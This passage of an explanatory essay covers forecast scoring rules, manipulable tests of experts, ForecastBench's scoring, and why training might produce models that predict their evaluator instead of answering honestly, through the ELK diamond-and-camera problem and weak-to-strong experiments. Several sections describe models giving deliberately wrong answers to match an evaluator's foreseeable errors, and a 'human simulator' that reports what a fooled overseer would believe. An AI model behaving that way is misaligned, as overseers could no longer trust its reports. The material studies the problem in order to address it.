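For r = 0.9, the best report is 0.1 + 0.8r = 0.82. Honestly reporting 0.9 adds only 0.08² = 0.0064 to the expected penalty. Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the model's belief from the report, since (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. They can't recover it from a copied 0.3, which is the same whatever the gauges show. If the model has to answer yes or no, the honest answer is still best, because 0.1 + 0.8r is above 0.5 exactly when r is.

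Ignoring random errors can worsen a forecaster's score more under other scoring rules. The logarithmic penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded answer, so it punishes confident mistakes severely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a constant rate of recording errors, a forecaster can improve this score by keeping its reports away from 0 and 1. The paper cites an error rate of 1–5% for one system that resolved forecasting questions by automated web search. At a 2% error rate, a model that is 99.9% sure of an event has an expected penalty of about 0.146 if it reports 0.999, but only 0.102 if it reports 0.979. Random errors therefore give the model a reason to report less certainty, but no reason to move its report towards anyone else's belief.

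The argument for honest yes/no answers also assumes that the evaluator's errors are equally common in both directions. Suppose the evaluator misses 40% of floods, because the water has sometimes gone by the time it looks, and never records a flood that didn't happen. If the model gives a flood probability r, the probability that the evaluator records one is 0.6r. At r = 0.9 this is 0.54, so "yes" still scores better, but at r = 0.8 it is 0.48, so "no" scores better even though the model believes a flood probably happened. The model can't tell which floods the evaluator will miss, but near the borderline it can score better by answering dishonestly because it knows which way the errors go.

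A model gains much more from dishonesty if it can also tell when the evaluator's errors will happen. Suppose a model knows for certain what the river will do in each of 100 weeks, and the evaluator is wrong in ten of them. If those ten are random, honest answers match about 90 verdicts, and no other policy does better on average. If instead all ten errors come in weeks when the sky over the road is clear and heavy rain has fallen upstream, a model that has noticed this can match all 100 verdicts by giving ten wrong answers. The evaluator is 90% accurate in both cases, so a developer can't tell from its accuracy alone how much a model could gain by copying it.

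The table gives the figures for the running example, with c = 1 for the bettor. Lower numbers are better for the model in every row.

| What the model wants to keep low | Reports 0.3 | Reports 0.6 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty against the outcome | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average penalty against the outcome, recorded with 10% random errors | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average penalty against the evaluator's own ruling | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
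| Bettor's average gain | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Bettor's largest possible gain | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

### The conditions for copying to pay

Copying is the best policy in only two rows of the table, so the first condition is that either the evaluator's own ruling determines the score or the model is minimizing the bettor's largest possible gain. Guarding against the worst case isn't enough by itself. A cautious forecaster whose penalty depends only on the outcome would report 0.5 regardless of q, because the penalty is then 0.25 whatever happens.

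The model must also be able to predict the evaluator's errors. In practice, it must know q roughly, and q must differ from r in ways the model can recognise. The evaluator must also not update its belief in response to outcomes. An evaluator that learned from 18 floods in 20 high-gauge weeks would soon put the probability of a flood in such weeks close to 0.9, and a model that copied it would be nearly right.

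These conditions can be partly met. Copying still earns some reward when the evaluator checks some of its verdicts against the facts or learns slowly. Several such cases have arisen in forecasting contests and benchmarks.

### Contests with one winner

Many contests score every forecast against the outcome with a proper rule and give the prize to whoever has the highest total. The reports that give a contestant the best chance of winning can differ from those that give the best expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proved that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving its reports towards those of its rivals, however many questions there are. This contradicts a common view that the difference stops mattering once there are enough questions.

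In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while its rivals know nothing and believe 0.5. Suppose the true probabilities are all 0.1 or 0.9, and call it an upset when the less likely result happens. If the informed forecaster gives the likelier result a probability of 0.5 + d, the share of upsets must be below (1 − d)/2 for it to beat a rival who reports 0.5. Honest reports of 0.9 therefore win if fewer than 30% of events are upsets. Reports of 0.7 have a worse expected score, but they win if fewer than 40% are.

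With 32 questions, the honest forecaster has only about a one in 1,200 chance of losing to such rivals, so hedging hardly matters. It matters much more when the honest forecaster's lead is small. If the true probabilities are 0.4 or 0.6, a forecaster who reports them honestly wins about 73% of the time over 32 questions, and one who reports 0.45 or 0.55 instead wins about 84% of the time.

These figures apply if the rivals keep reporting 0.5, but the rivals have reasons not to. A forecaster who is behind can improve its chance of winning by making extreme reports, because they make its total score more variable. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither can predict the other's reports well. So the incentive to hedge depends on being able to predict rivals, much as the incentive to copy depends on being able to predict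 the evaluator.

The evidence from actual contests mostly concerns the opposite strategy. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning and preferred predictions that few competitors had made. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, likewise argue that prizes for the top few places in Metaculus tournaments encourage people to distort their probabilities. Both are good evidence that contestants have reason to depart from r. The claim that leaders do so by moving closer to their rivals is so far supported only by a theorem, not by observation.

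### ForecastBench and the crowd

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Some of its questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and can stay open for years. To avoid waiting, the benchmark used a provisional penalty, which was the squared difference between the system's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before scoring. Once a question was resolved, the actual outcome replaced the crowd forecast in this calculation.

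The provisional score is the (p − q)² rule with the crowd as evaluator. If the crowd stays at 0.3, copying it brings no penalty, while honestly reporting 0.9 brings a penalty of 0.36. Paleka and colleagues pointed out that a system able to look up the current crowd forecast could trivially match the standard on unresolved questions. Karger and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem. When a system gave no forecast on a market question, they filled in the crowd's forecast so that nobody would gain an advantage just by scraping the market websites.

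Unlike a frozen evaluator, the crowd can update before the scoring date. Karger and colleagues justified the rule on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Suppose the crowd has probability w of learning the gauge readings before the scoring date and moving from 0.3 to 0.9. Its expected forecast on that date is 0.3 + 0.6w, and this is the system's best report. If the crowd is sure to catch up, the best report is the system's honest forecast of 0.9. If the crowd has an even chance of catching up, the best report is 0.6. The rule therefore encouraged copying most on questions where the crowd was slow to learn.

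The benchmark's operators have since changed the ranking. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a score that allows for how hard each question was, using the market's own error as the measure of difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula. Apart from a constant, the score for a market question with price m is

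(p − y)² − (m − y)²

Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can't affect the second term, so the best report is again r. With m = 0.3 in the road example, a copier scores zero, while an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.36.

The operators don't specify in their post whether unresolved questions still count. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's code and data to recompute one published score, that of the superforecasters (people with consistently strong forecasting records). Using only the 57 market questions from their round that had been resolved, Dominus got 75.58 on the benchmark's hundred-point index, compared with the published 75.6. This is strong evidence that the main leaderboard no longer uses the crowd's opinion in place of the outcome.

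The new score can also be read as a bet. The forecaster's advantage over the market, (m − y)² − (p − y)², equals

2(p − m)(y − (p + m)/2)

The forecaster would gain this amount by buying 2(p − m) tickets at a price halfway between its own probability and the market's. The best report was 0.6 because the fixed-belief bettor traded at the forecaster's price. Trading at the halfway price changes the best report to 0.9.

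Systems still stay close to the market price under the new score. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, then the best language model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the recent prices included in its instructions. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. They call this a shortcut, which is fair if the aim is to measure a model's own forecasting ability. But a model with no access to the news may have no better evidence than the price, so staying close to it isn't necessarily belief-copying.

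*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports results that support this reading. On the market questions from an early round of ForecastBench, the price alone had an average Brier penalty of 0.096. The best overall language-model forecaster in the original ForecastBench tests had seen the price but scored 0.109 on the same questions, so its adjustments made the forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues built a system that searched the news, which gave it information of its own. It scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 when it combined that information with the price.

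Few systems have managed that on the live benchmark. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested in August 2026, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to many of them, because they had seen only a price from about ten days earlier. The operators' own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without a price and 68.1 with one. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged.

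Two forecasters beat the due-date price by margins that are statistically significant when each is tested alone. The superforecasters beat it by 0.017 Brier points, and a system from the company Cassi AI beat it by 0.022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the Cassi AI system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Under the earlier provisional rule, both forecasters would have been penalized on open questions wherever they disagreed with a crowd whose forecast had not yet moved.

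## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a test it knows in advance?

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass if the test has a fixed deadline and reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities. The evaluator here is a statistical test, a rule that compares forecasts with outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. It has no belief about whether the road will flood. The test always takes outcomes into account, but a forecaster without gauge readings can still pass by knowing the rule.

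### What a test has to do

In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), the forecaster hands over a theory before any data arrive. The theory is a rule that gives next week's flood probability after every possible history of floods and dry weeks. For each theory, the test lists the sequences of outcomes that would make it fail. If the outcomes follow the theory's probabilities, the test must pass it with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. The tester doesn't know which theories are plausible, so this must hold for every theory.

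A test is manipulable if a forecaster can pick its theory at random, with probabilities worked out from the test alone, and be likely to pass no matter which sequence of outcomes occurs. "Likely" refers only to the forecaster's random choice, because the definition assumes nothing about how the outcomes are generated.

Suppose a test lasts one week and may fail a true theory with probability at most ε = 0.05. It cannot fail a forecast that gives a flood a 0.3 chance, because failing that forecast after a flood would mean failing a true theory 30% of the time. The test can fail only forecasts of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, so a forecaster who knows nothing can pass by forecasting 0.5.

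Over ten weeks there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a forecaster who says 0.5 every week gives them all the same probability. The test may therefore fail that theory on up to 51 of them, such as the 22 with at most one flood or at least nine. Always saying 0.5 is no longer safe, but there is still a safe way to choose a theory at random.

### Calibration without knowledge

The first result of this kind was about calibration. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't do this on sequences like Dawid's, in which each outcome depends on the forecast. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that Foster and Vohra's paper was published seven years after the technical report, and that many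 journals rejected it without review because the result "cannot be true".

Hart's proof uses a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker, who decides each day whether it rains. The rainmaker can see past forecasts and can also randomize.

1. Make the game finite by fixing the number of days and allowing only forecasts that are multiples of 10%.
2. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, though not how the dice will land. It can then work out each day's probability of rain and announce the rounded figure. It says 70% when the probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain should be within 5 points of the average probability, so it is between 60% and 80%.
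3. The forecaster therefore has a reply to every rainmaker strategy that keeps the calibration error to 10 points or less.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem now reverses the order. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to each strategy, it also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The last step would usually be a fallacy. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The step works here because the game is finite and both players can randomise. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same face. That player can beat heads or tails if it knows which is coming, but no single face beats both. If the opponent tosses its coin, even the best reply wins only half the time, and the matching player can guarantee winning half the time by tossing its own coin.

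Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points. The proof shows that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it, whereas defensive forecasting calculates each forecast. The randomising also can't be too coarse. V'yugin (2008) proved in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that if the available forecasts are always at least 0.1 apart, some sequence of outcomes keeps bringing the calibration error back to at least 0.025.

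### From calibration to every test with a deadline

A tester could respond by checking more patterns. Suppose the outcomes repeat the cycle dry, dry, flood, flood, and the forecaster always says 0.5. The forecasts match the frequency of floods overall, in odd weeks and in even weeks. But they fail a check on the weeks that follow two dry ones, because the road floods in every such week.

But extra checks don't solve the problem. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that a single forecasting scheme can eventually satisfy every check of this type that a computer could carry out.

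*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to any test that passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. The proof follows the same steps as Hart's, with a pass or fail as the score. If the forecaster knew the strategy of Nature, the player who picks the outcomes, it could announce the true probabilities, and the test would have to pass it. A more general minimax theorem then provides a single randomised strategy that passes on every sequence. The test is therefore manipulable because it is required to pass real experts.

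Nature does no better by randomising too. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between a road that floods with probability 0.2 every week and one that floods with probability 0.8. That lottery is a process with correct forecasts, which start at 0.5 and move towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the outcomes come in. A forecaster who knows the lottery but not how the coin landed can give those forecasts, and the test has to pass them.

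### Tests that look only at the forecasts made

Most practical tests, including calibration tests, are prequential, a term due to Dawid. A prequential test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts the forecaster made. It doesn't depend on what the forecaster would have said in week six if week five had been dry instead of wet. Two theories that give the same forecasts on the sequence that occurred must therefore get the same verdict.

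This leaves the forecaster a lot of freedom. It gives one number at a time, after seeing all earlier outcomes, and whether it passes doesn't depend on what it would have forecast had those outcomes been different. Sandroni's theorem covers prequential tests with a deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests that can fail a forecaster at any time, however late. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that the result holds even for tests that use an infinite record, provided the test is a Borel function, which is a very broad class. Shmaya found two exceptions, both impractical. The first is a test that can only be constructed with the axiom of choice, and the second requires forecasts of events that no finite record can settle, such as whether the road will flood infinitely often.

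### Asking for the whole theory

Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the result by making the test depend on the whole theory, including its forecasts for histories that never happen. Their "global category test" starts from a list of sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. For each sequence on the list, the tester finds an opening stretch long enough that the theory gives it a very low probability, not counting any probability the theory gives to the listed sequence itself. If the theory treats each week as a fair coin flip and the listed sequence is always dry, the first ten weeks have a probability of 1/1,024. The tester repeats this with lower and lower probability limits. The theory fails if the actual sequence is not on the list but begins with one of the chosen stretches at every limit.

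The limits at each level add up to at most 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a true theory has no chance of failing at every level. But each theory fails on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense. This remains true when the forecaster picks its theory at random, so there are always sequences on which the random choice is certain to fail.

"Large" here is meant in the topological sense and does not mean probable. The set on which a theory passes is topologically small, yet the theory assigns that set a probability of one. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, and they don't recommend the test.

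A version of the test can fail a theory after finitely many weeks, but Foster and Vohra note in their survey that the wait can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster. The tester can't shorten the wait by setting a date for passing, because Olszewski and Sandroni prove that any test that decides every pass in finite time is manipulable, even if the tester sees the whole theory.

### Ruling out some processes

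A tester who knows something about the river is in a much better position. Suppose floods are independent from week to week and have the same unknown probability each week. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a simple test for this case. To pass, the forecaster must state the same probability every week, and it must equal the long-run frequency of floods.

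A finite version of the test also works. Suppose the forecaster must give one fixed number in week one, and passes if that number is within 0.05 of the observed frequency after 1,000 weeks. A forecaster who knows the true probability passes more than 99% of the time, but one who knows nothing can't guarantee much more than a one in ten chance of passing.

The minimax argument doesn't work here because of Nature's lottery between 0.2 and 0.8. The correct forecasts for the lottery change from week to week, and this test fails anyone whose forecasts change. The test doesn't have to pass those correct forecasts, because the lottery isn't one of the processes that the tester considers possible.

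If the tester allows such lotteries, the possible processes are the exchangeable ones, in which the order of floods and dry weeks doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Sandroni and Shmaya show that every prequential test with a deadline is then manipulable again, even though a long enough finite record gives the flood probability to any desired precision. With an infinite record, they can construct a test that isn't manipulable, because the record reveals the flood probability exactly and the forecasts reveal exactly which lottery the forecaster claimed.

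The tester's prior knowledge can also be a probability distribution over processes. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a tester with suitable prior beliefs can usually distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones. However, informed forecasters fail the test when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities without them.

### Hiding the test

A forecaster who knows nothing may be able to pass even when the tester keeps the choice of test secret. If the forecaster knows the odds with which the tester picks among several tests, the mixture is in effect one known test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that such a mixture of prequential tests is manipulable if it is certain to pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. In one of their examples, whichever test the tester draws, the forecaster would almost certainly fail on some sequences.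 But those sequences differ between tests, so no single sequence is likely to make the forecaster fail under most of them.

Keeping the test secret is more useful if the forecaster can't assign probabilities to the possible tests, because no single strategy can manipulate every prequential test. This matters to developers who hide checks from language models.

Limited computing power is another obstacle for the forecaster. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that runs quickly, in which the outcomes spell out a number followed by its factors. The test fails forecasters who give a low probability to correct factorisations that then appear. A forecaster who knows nothing would have to factor large numbers to pass, and common encryption schemes rely on that being hard.

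### Comparing rivals

Adding a second forecaster changes the problem more than adding a second test. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. In the weeks when one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%, for example, the observed frequency can't match both forecasts, so if this happens often enough, at least one forecaster must fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. When such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails under all but a topologically small set of processes, though "small" has the same drawback as before.

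*Comparative Testing of Experts*, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), gives a test that identifies which of two forecasters is informed within a fixed time. In effect, the test compares the probabilities the two gave to what happened. Suppose one gives a flood a probability of 0.9 in high-gauge weeks and the other gives it 0.3. Each flood multiplies the first forecaster's advantage by 3, and each dry week divides it by 7. After nine floods in ten high-gauge weeks, the advantage is about 2,800 to one.

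Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a rival makes such a difference. If a fair coin toss sets an event's probability at either 0.2 or 0.8, a lone forecaster who doesn't know the result is correct to start at 0.5. A rival who knows the result forecasts 0.2 or 0.8 from the first week and does better.

A test that compares two forecasters depends on one of them being informed. The survey by Foster and Vohra cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can still pass a comparative test. Also, a forecaster who knows its rival's method and the rule for comparing them again faces a test it knows in advance.

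### Why a penalty doesn't scare off the ignorant

Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays a forecaster a reward u for a theory and charges a penalty d if the theory fails the test. The tester hopes the penalty will lead ignorant forecasters to refuse the contract while informed ones still sign.

Take u = 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.05. An informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time, so it expects at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and signs. A forecaster that was sure to fail would lose 9 by signing. But if the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can also hold its chance of failing to about 5%, whatever the river does, so it also expects about 0.5, even if it judges every contract by the worst case. A larger penalty can't deter only the ignorant forecaster, because once d exceeds 20, an informed forecaster who fails 5% of the time would also refuse to sign.

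If the test is nonmanipulable, a forecaster who judges by the worst case refuses to sign the contract, because on some sequences it would almost certainly incur the penalty. Olszewski and Sandroni concede that a less pessimistic forecaster might still sign.

The argument assumes that an expert's knowledge is complete when the contract is signed. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023, revised December 2026) instead defines an expert as someone who can find things out. To apply its example to the road, suppose the flood probability is either 3/4 or 1/4, and a gauge reading indicates the right one three times in four. The contract pays the forecaster 7.5. The forecaster names the less likely outcome and pays a penalty of 16 if that outcome occurs.

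A forecaster who can't read gauges and thinks the two probabilities equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time. The expected payoff is 7.5 − 8 = −0.5, so this forecaster refuses. A forecaster who starts with the same belief but can take a reading at a cost of 1 pays the penalty only 3/8 of the time, expects 7.5 − 6 − 1 = 0.5, and signs. An ignorant forecaster who feels confident about the river will still sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter ignorant forecasters under every possible belief.

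The tester may not need to know who is ignorant. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, propose contracts under which a decision maker follows the forecasts but dismisses the forecaster if the average payoff falls below what its usual decisions would have earned. A sufficiently patient decision maker gets almost the full benefit of a real expert and loses almost nothing to an ignorant one.

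### What a pass shows

Olszewski and Sandroni point out that these results are good news for a forecaster who only wants to be calibrated, since it can be calibrated whatever the weather turns out to be.

A forecaster who passes a known test this way succeeds by knowing the evaluator, as a copier does. But the forecaster isn't copying beliefs, because the test has no q to report and the forecaster has to respond to outcomes. A pass shows that the forecasts fit the test, but a forecaster with no information about the river could have produced the same fit.

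Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, a penalty that adds a calibration error to a "refinement" term measuring how well the forecasts sort the cases. Suppose the gauges are high in a quarter of all weeks, and the road floods in 90% of those weeks and 10% of the others, or 30% of weeks overall. A forecaster who always says 0.3 has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. One who says 0.9 when the gauges are high and 0.1 otherwise also has a calibration error of zero, but a Brier score of 0.09. A tester who saw only the 0.21 couldn't tell whether the forecaster had missed something or the floods were hard to predict, but the rival's 0.09 shows that better forecasts were possible.

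## Why would training produce a model that predicts its evaluator?

Training doesn't always find the policy with the best possible score. It gradually adjusts a model towards answers that scored well, and very different ways of producing answers can earn the same scores. So a model may never learn to copy its evaluator, even when copying would raise its score. It may also learn to predict its evaluator when honest answers would have scored just as well.

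### Two policies with one training record

Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the river, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They want the model to report what it knows, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the intended policy. But the model could score just as well by giving the answer it predicts a person would give. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy, because the model answers well only as a means to a good score. If something other than human answers determines the score, the instrumental policy is to predict that instead.

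*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that grew out of work with Christiano, compares an honest model with one that mimics human answers. Both build the same picture of the world from the input and draw the same conclusions from it, differing only in the last step. The honest model translates the question into its own internal terms, finds the answer there and translates it back into ordinary language. The mimicking model searches its conclusions for one of the form "a person asked this would reply as follows" and gives that reply. It can treat the question as just a string of characters.

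In the road example, both models use the gauges to estimate a 0.9 probability of a flood. The honest model reports 0.9, while the mimicking model reports the evaluator's 0.3. If the evaluator can see the water, both models report that the road is flooded. A training set of only such easy cases gives the two policies identical scores. Their reports differ when the evaluator is mistaken or can't tell, which is also when a model whose estimates are more accurate than the evaluator's would be most useful.

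### Why training might favour the instrumental policy

Some of the answers in any real training set are wrong, and a model that can foresee the errors scores better by repeating them, as in the earlier example of the 100 weeks. A few foreseeable errors can outweigh a strong initial tendency towards honesty. Suppose training works like Bayesian updating, and each policy gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.98 and the other answer 0.02. The policies do equally well on every correctly labelled question, but each foreseeable error shifts the odds towards the instrumental policy by a factor of 0.98/0.02 = 49. If the honest policy started out a thousand times as probable, two such errors would put it behind, because 49² is 2,401. Random errors would not change the odds, since neither policy predicts them. Real training is only loosely like this, but the calculation shows how a training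 set with nearly all its labels right could still favour the instrumental policy.

Training could produce such a model even when every label is right, because the instrumental policy may be simpler to specify than the honest one. A model that has learned to predict people's behaviour already contains a model of people, and the instrumental policy only has to look up what those people would say. The honest policy needs a translation between the model's internal terms and ordinary language, which could be long and complicated. If the translation took 10,000 bits to specify and the lookup took 1,000, a training procedure biased towards short descriptions would favour the lookup.

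The opposing view is that honest answering is simpler to learn. "Answer as well as you can" sounds much less convoluted than "work out who is marking this, what they believe, and say that". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* also points out a gap in the bit-counting argument. A model of people has to include a lot about how people use language, and the honest policy can reuse it. The post's answer to whether this saves as many bits as the translation requires is "very plausibly yes". In that case, neither policy would be simpler than the other by this count.

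According to the post, reuse could fail in two ways. The model might represent people at the level of neurons, and so contain no readable dictionary to reuse. Or it might contain a usable dictionary along with the mistakes and biases of the people it describes. A policy that reused all of this would repeat their mistakes and be no more truthful than the mimic.

Christiano proposed a way to offset the bits that the translation needs. The model would have both an honest output and a mimicking output, and training would require the two to agree on questions that people answer correctly. Very few possible models of people satisfy that requirement, so imposing it supplies information that the model would otherwise have to store. On the figures above, the two outputs take 11,000 bits and the requirement saves at most 10,000, which leaves 1,000, the same as the lookup alone. Even if the proposal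 worked perfectly, it would only remove the lookup's size advantage.

The post then argues against several versions of the idea. One version requires agreement only on questions that the modelled person ought to understand. A modelled person who understands nothing meets this requirement automatically, so it may supply almost none of the missing information. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

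The last reason to expect the instrumental policy is that the AI system and its evaluator may use different concepts. The system might describe an illness in terms of bacteria while the evaluator thinks only in terms of "sick" and "well". To answer honestly, the system would then have to translate its concepts into the evaluator's. It can avoid this by predicting what the evaluator will see, and then what someone who saw that would conclude. This method gives good answers as long as appearances aren't misleading.

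### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, uses a story about a stolen diamond to study this detour. An AI system guards a diamond, and the diamond's owner watches the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers the owner's questions. A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The owner then asks whether the diamond is still there.

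1. The predictor's state includes the theft and the hacked camera, since both affect what the camera shows.
2. A reporter that takes the detour uses that state to work out the camera picture, and then works out what a person looking at the picture would believe. It answers "yes". This reporter is a human simulator.
3. A reporter that has the map finds whatever in the state represents the diamond itself, and puts that into words. It answers "no". This reporter is a direct translator.

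Both reporters say "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when the thief takes it in full view of the camera, so training on cases that people can judge can't separate them. If a fooled owner labels a case like the hacked one, training penalises the translator.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce the translator, and received 197 proposals. Its summary, *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), groups the proposals by what goes wrong. One group added a reward for reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera picture is the same. But a simulator can earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the picture, and answers as if that one were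 real, so its answers vary without becoming more truthful.

A subtler proposal was to penalise sudden changes of answer. Training could compare pairs of situations in which the predictor's internal states are close, and penalise a reporter whose answers about them are far apart. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera with a film of the diamond playing on it. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator's answers about them are almost the same. A human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" in the ninth attempt to "the diamond is safe" in the tenth, so it would be penalised.

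This fails if small changes inside the predictor don't correspond to small changes in the world. A predictor might store what it knows as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes the facts it describes. An honest translator's answers would then have to change abruptly, and the simulator's might change more smoothly. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had found no definition of continuity that avoids these problems.

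These worst-case arguments show that a given reward doesn't guarantee honesty, but they don't show that training usually produces a simulator. For at least one proposal, the Center expected a more mixed result. That proposal compresses the predictor's state so that it can answer many questions but hides what a person will see. In practice, the Center expected the best compression to resemble direct translation in some places and human imitation in others. A real model could likewise be honest about some subjects and imitate human answers on others.

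### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers could also predict the evaluator themselves, to interpret its verdicts correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known that the viewers believed they were seeing a grasp, they could have credited the reward to grasping instead.

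The evaluator assigns a value to each feature of a stretch of behaviour, such as "the hand grasps the ball". The true worth of the behaviour is the sum of these values, each weighted by how fully the feature is actually present. The feedback is the same sum, but weighted by how fully the evaluator believes each feature is present.

Suppose a learner must infer the value of two features, grasping the ball (worth G) and having the hand near the ball (worth N). The hand is only near the ball, but the camera angle fools a viewer into believing it has grasped the ball, and the viewer gives a score of 10. A naive learner concludes that N = 10. A learner that knows what the viewer believed concludes only that G + N = 10, which fits many values of G and N. The viewer then sees a hand near the ball from the side, correctly believes that there is no grasp, and gives a score of 1. The second learner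 can now conclude that N = 1 and G = 9.

The second viewing resolves the ambiguity because the viewer's beliefs differ between the two cases. If every video made viewers believe in both features or in neither, no amount of feedback could separate G from N. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations cover every combination of features possible in the environment.

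The proof assumes that the developers know exactly what the evaluator believes and which features the evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré concede that this is unrealistic. They show that a richer model can stand in for the true one if a linear translation connects its features to the evaluator's and is consistent with the evaluator's beliefs. They tentatively suggest building this richer model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and it does not replace a direct translator. The method can establish that the owner values a diamond on the pedestal and not a picture of one, but it does not determine which of them is in the room.

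### What strong students do with a weak teacher's mistakes

The bit-counting and the diamond are thought experiments, but Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran an actual experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small language model label a set of questions, then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The small model is a fixed evaluator that has less knowledge than the larger model. If the larger model had learned the instrumental policy, it would reproduce the small model's mistakes.

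The students mostly did better than that. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it reached when trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling was 90%, the student would score 75%. The share of the gap recovered rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to strengthen the student's confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher. Larger students also repeated the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

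This is good evidence for the opposing view, since training on flawed labels brought out much of what the students already knew. But the students recovered far less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On that task, students much stronger than their teachers first improved and then got worse during training, which suggests that they had begun to fit the errors in the labels.

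Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up might make imitation unusually hard. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much more easily than those of a small neural network. A small network's errors may be almost random from the student's perspective, so the student would have to memorise many of them to imitate them. The students of 2023 were also much weaker than current models, which are far better at modelling people. So the experiment shows that strong models don't automatically copy a weak teacher's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about a strong model that can predict its human teacher's mistakes.

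### How habits spread in reinforcement learning

The students in those experiments learned from a fixed list of labels. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so training can reinforce a habit only if it already appears in some of them.
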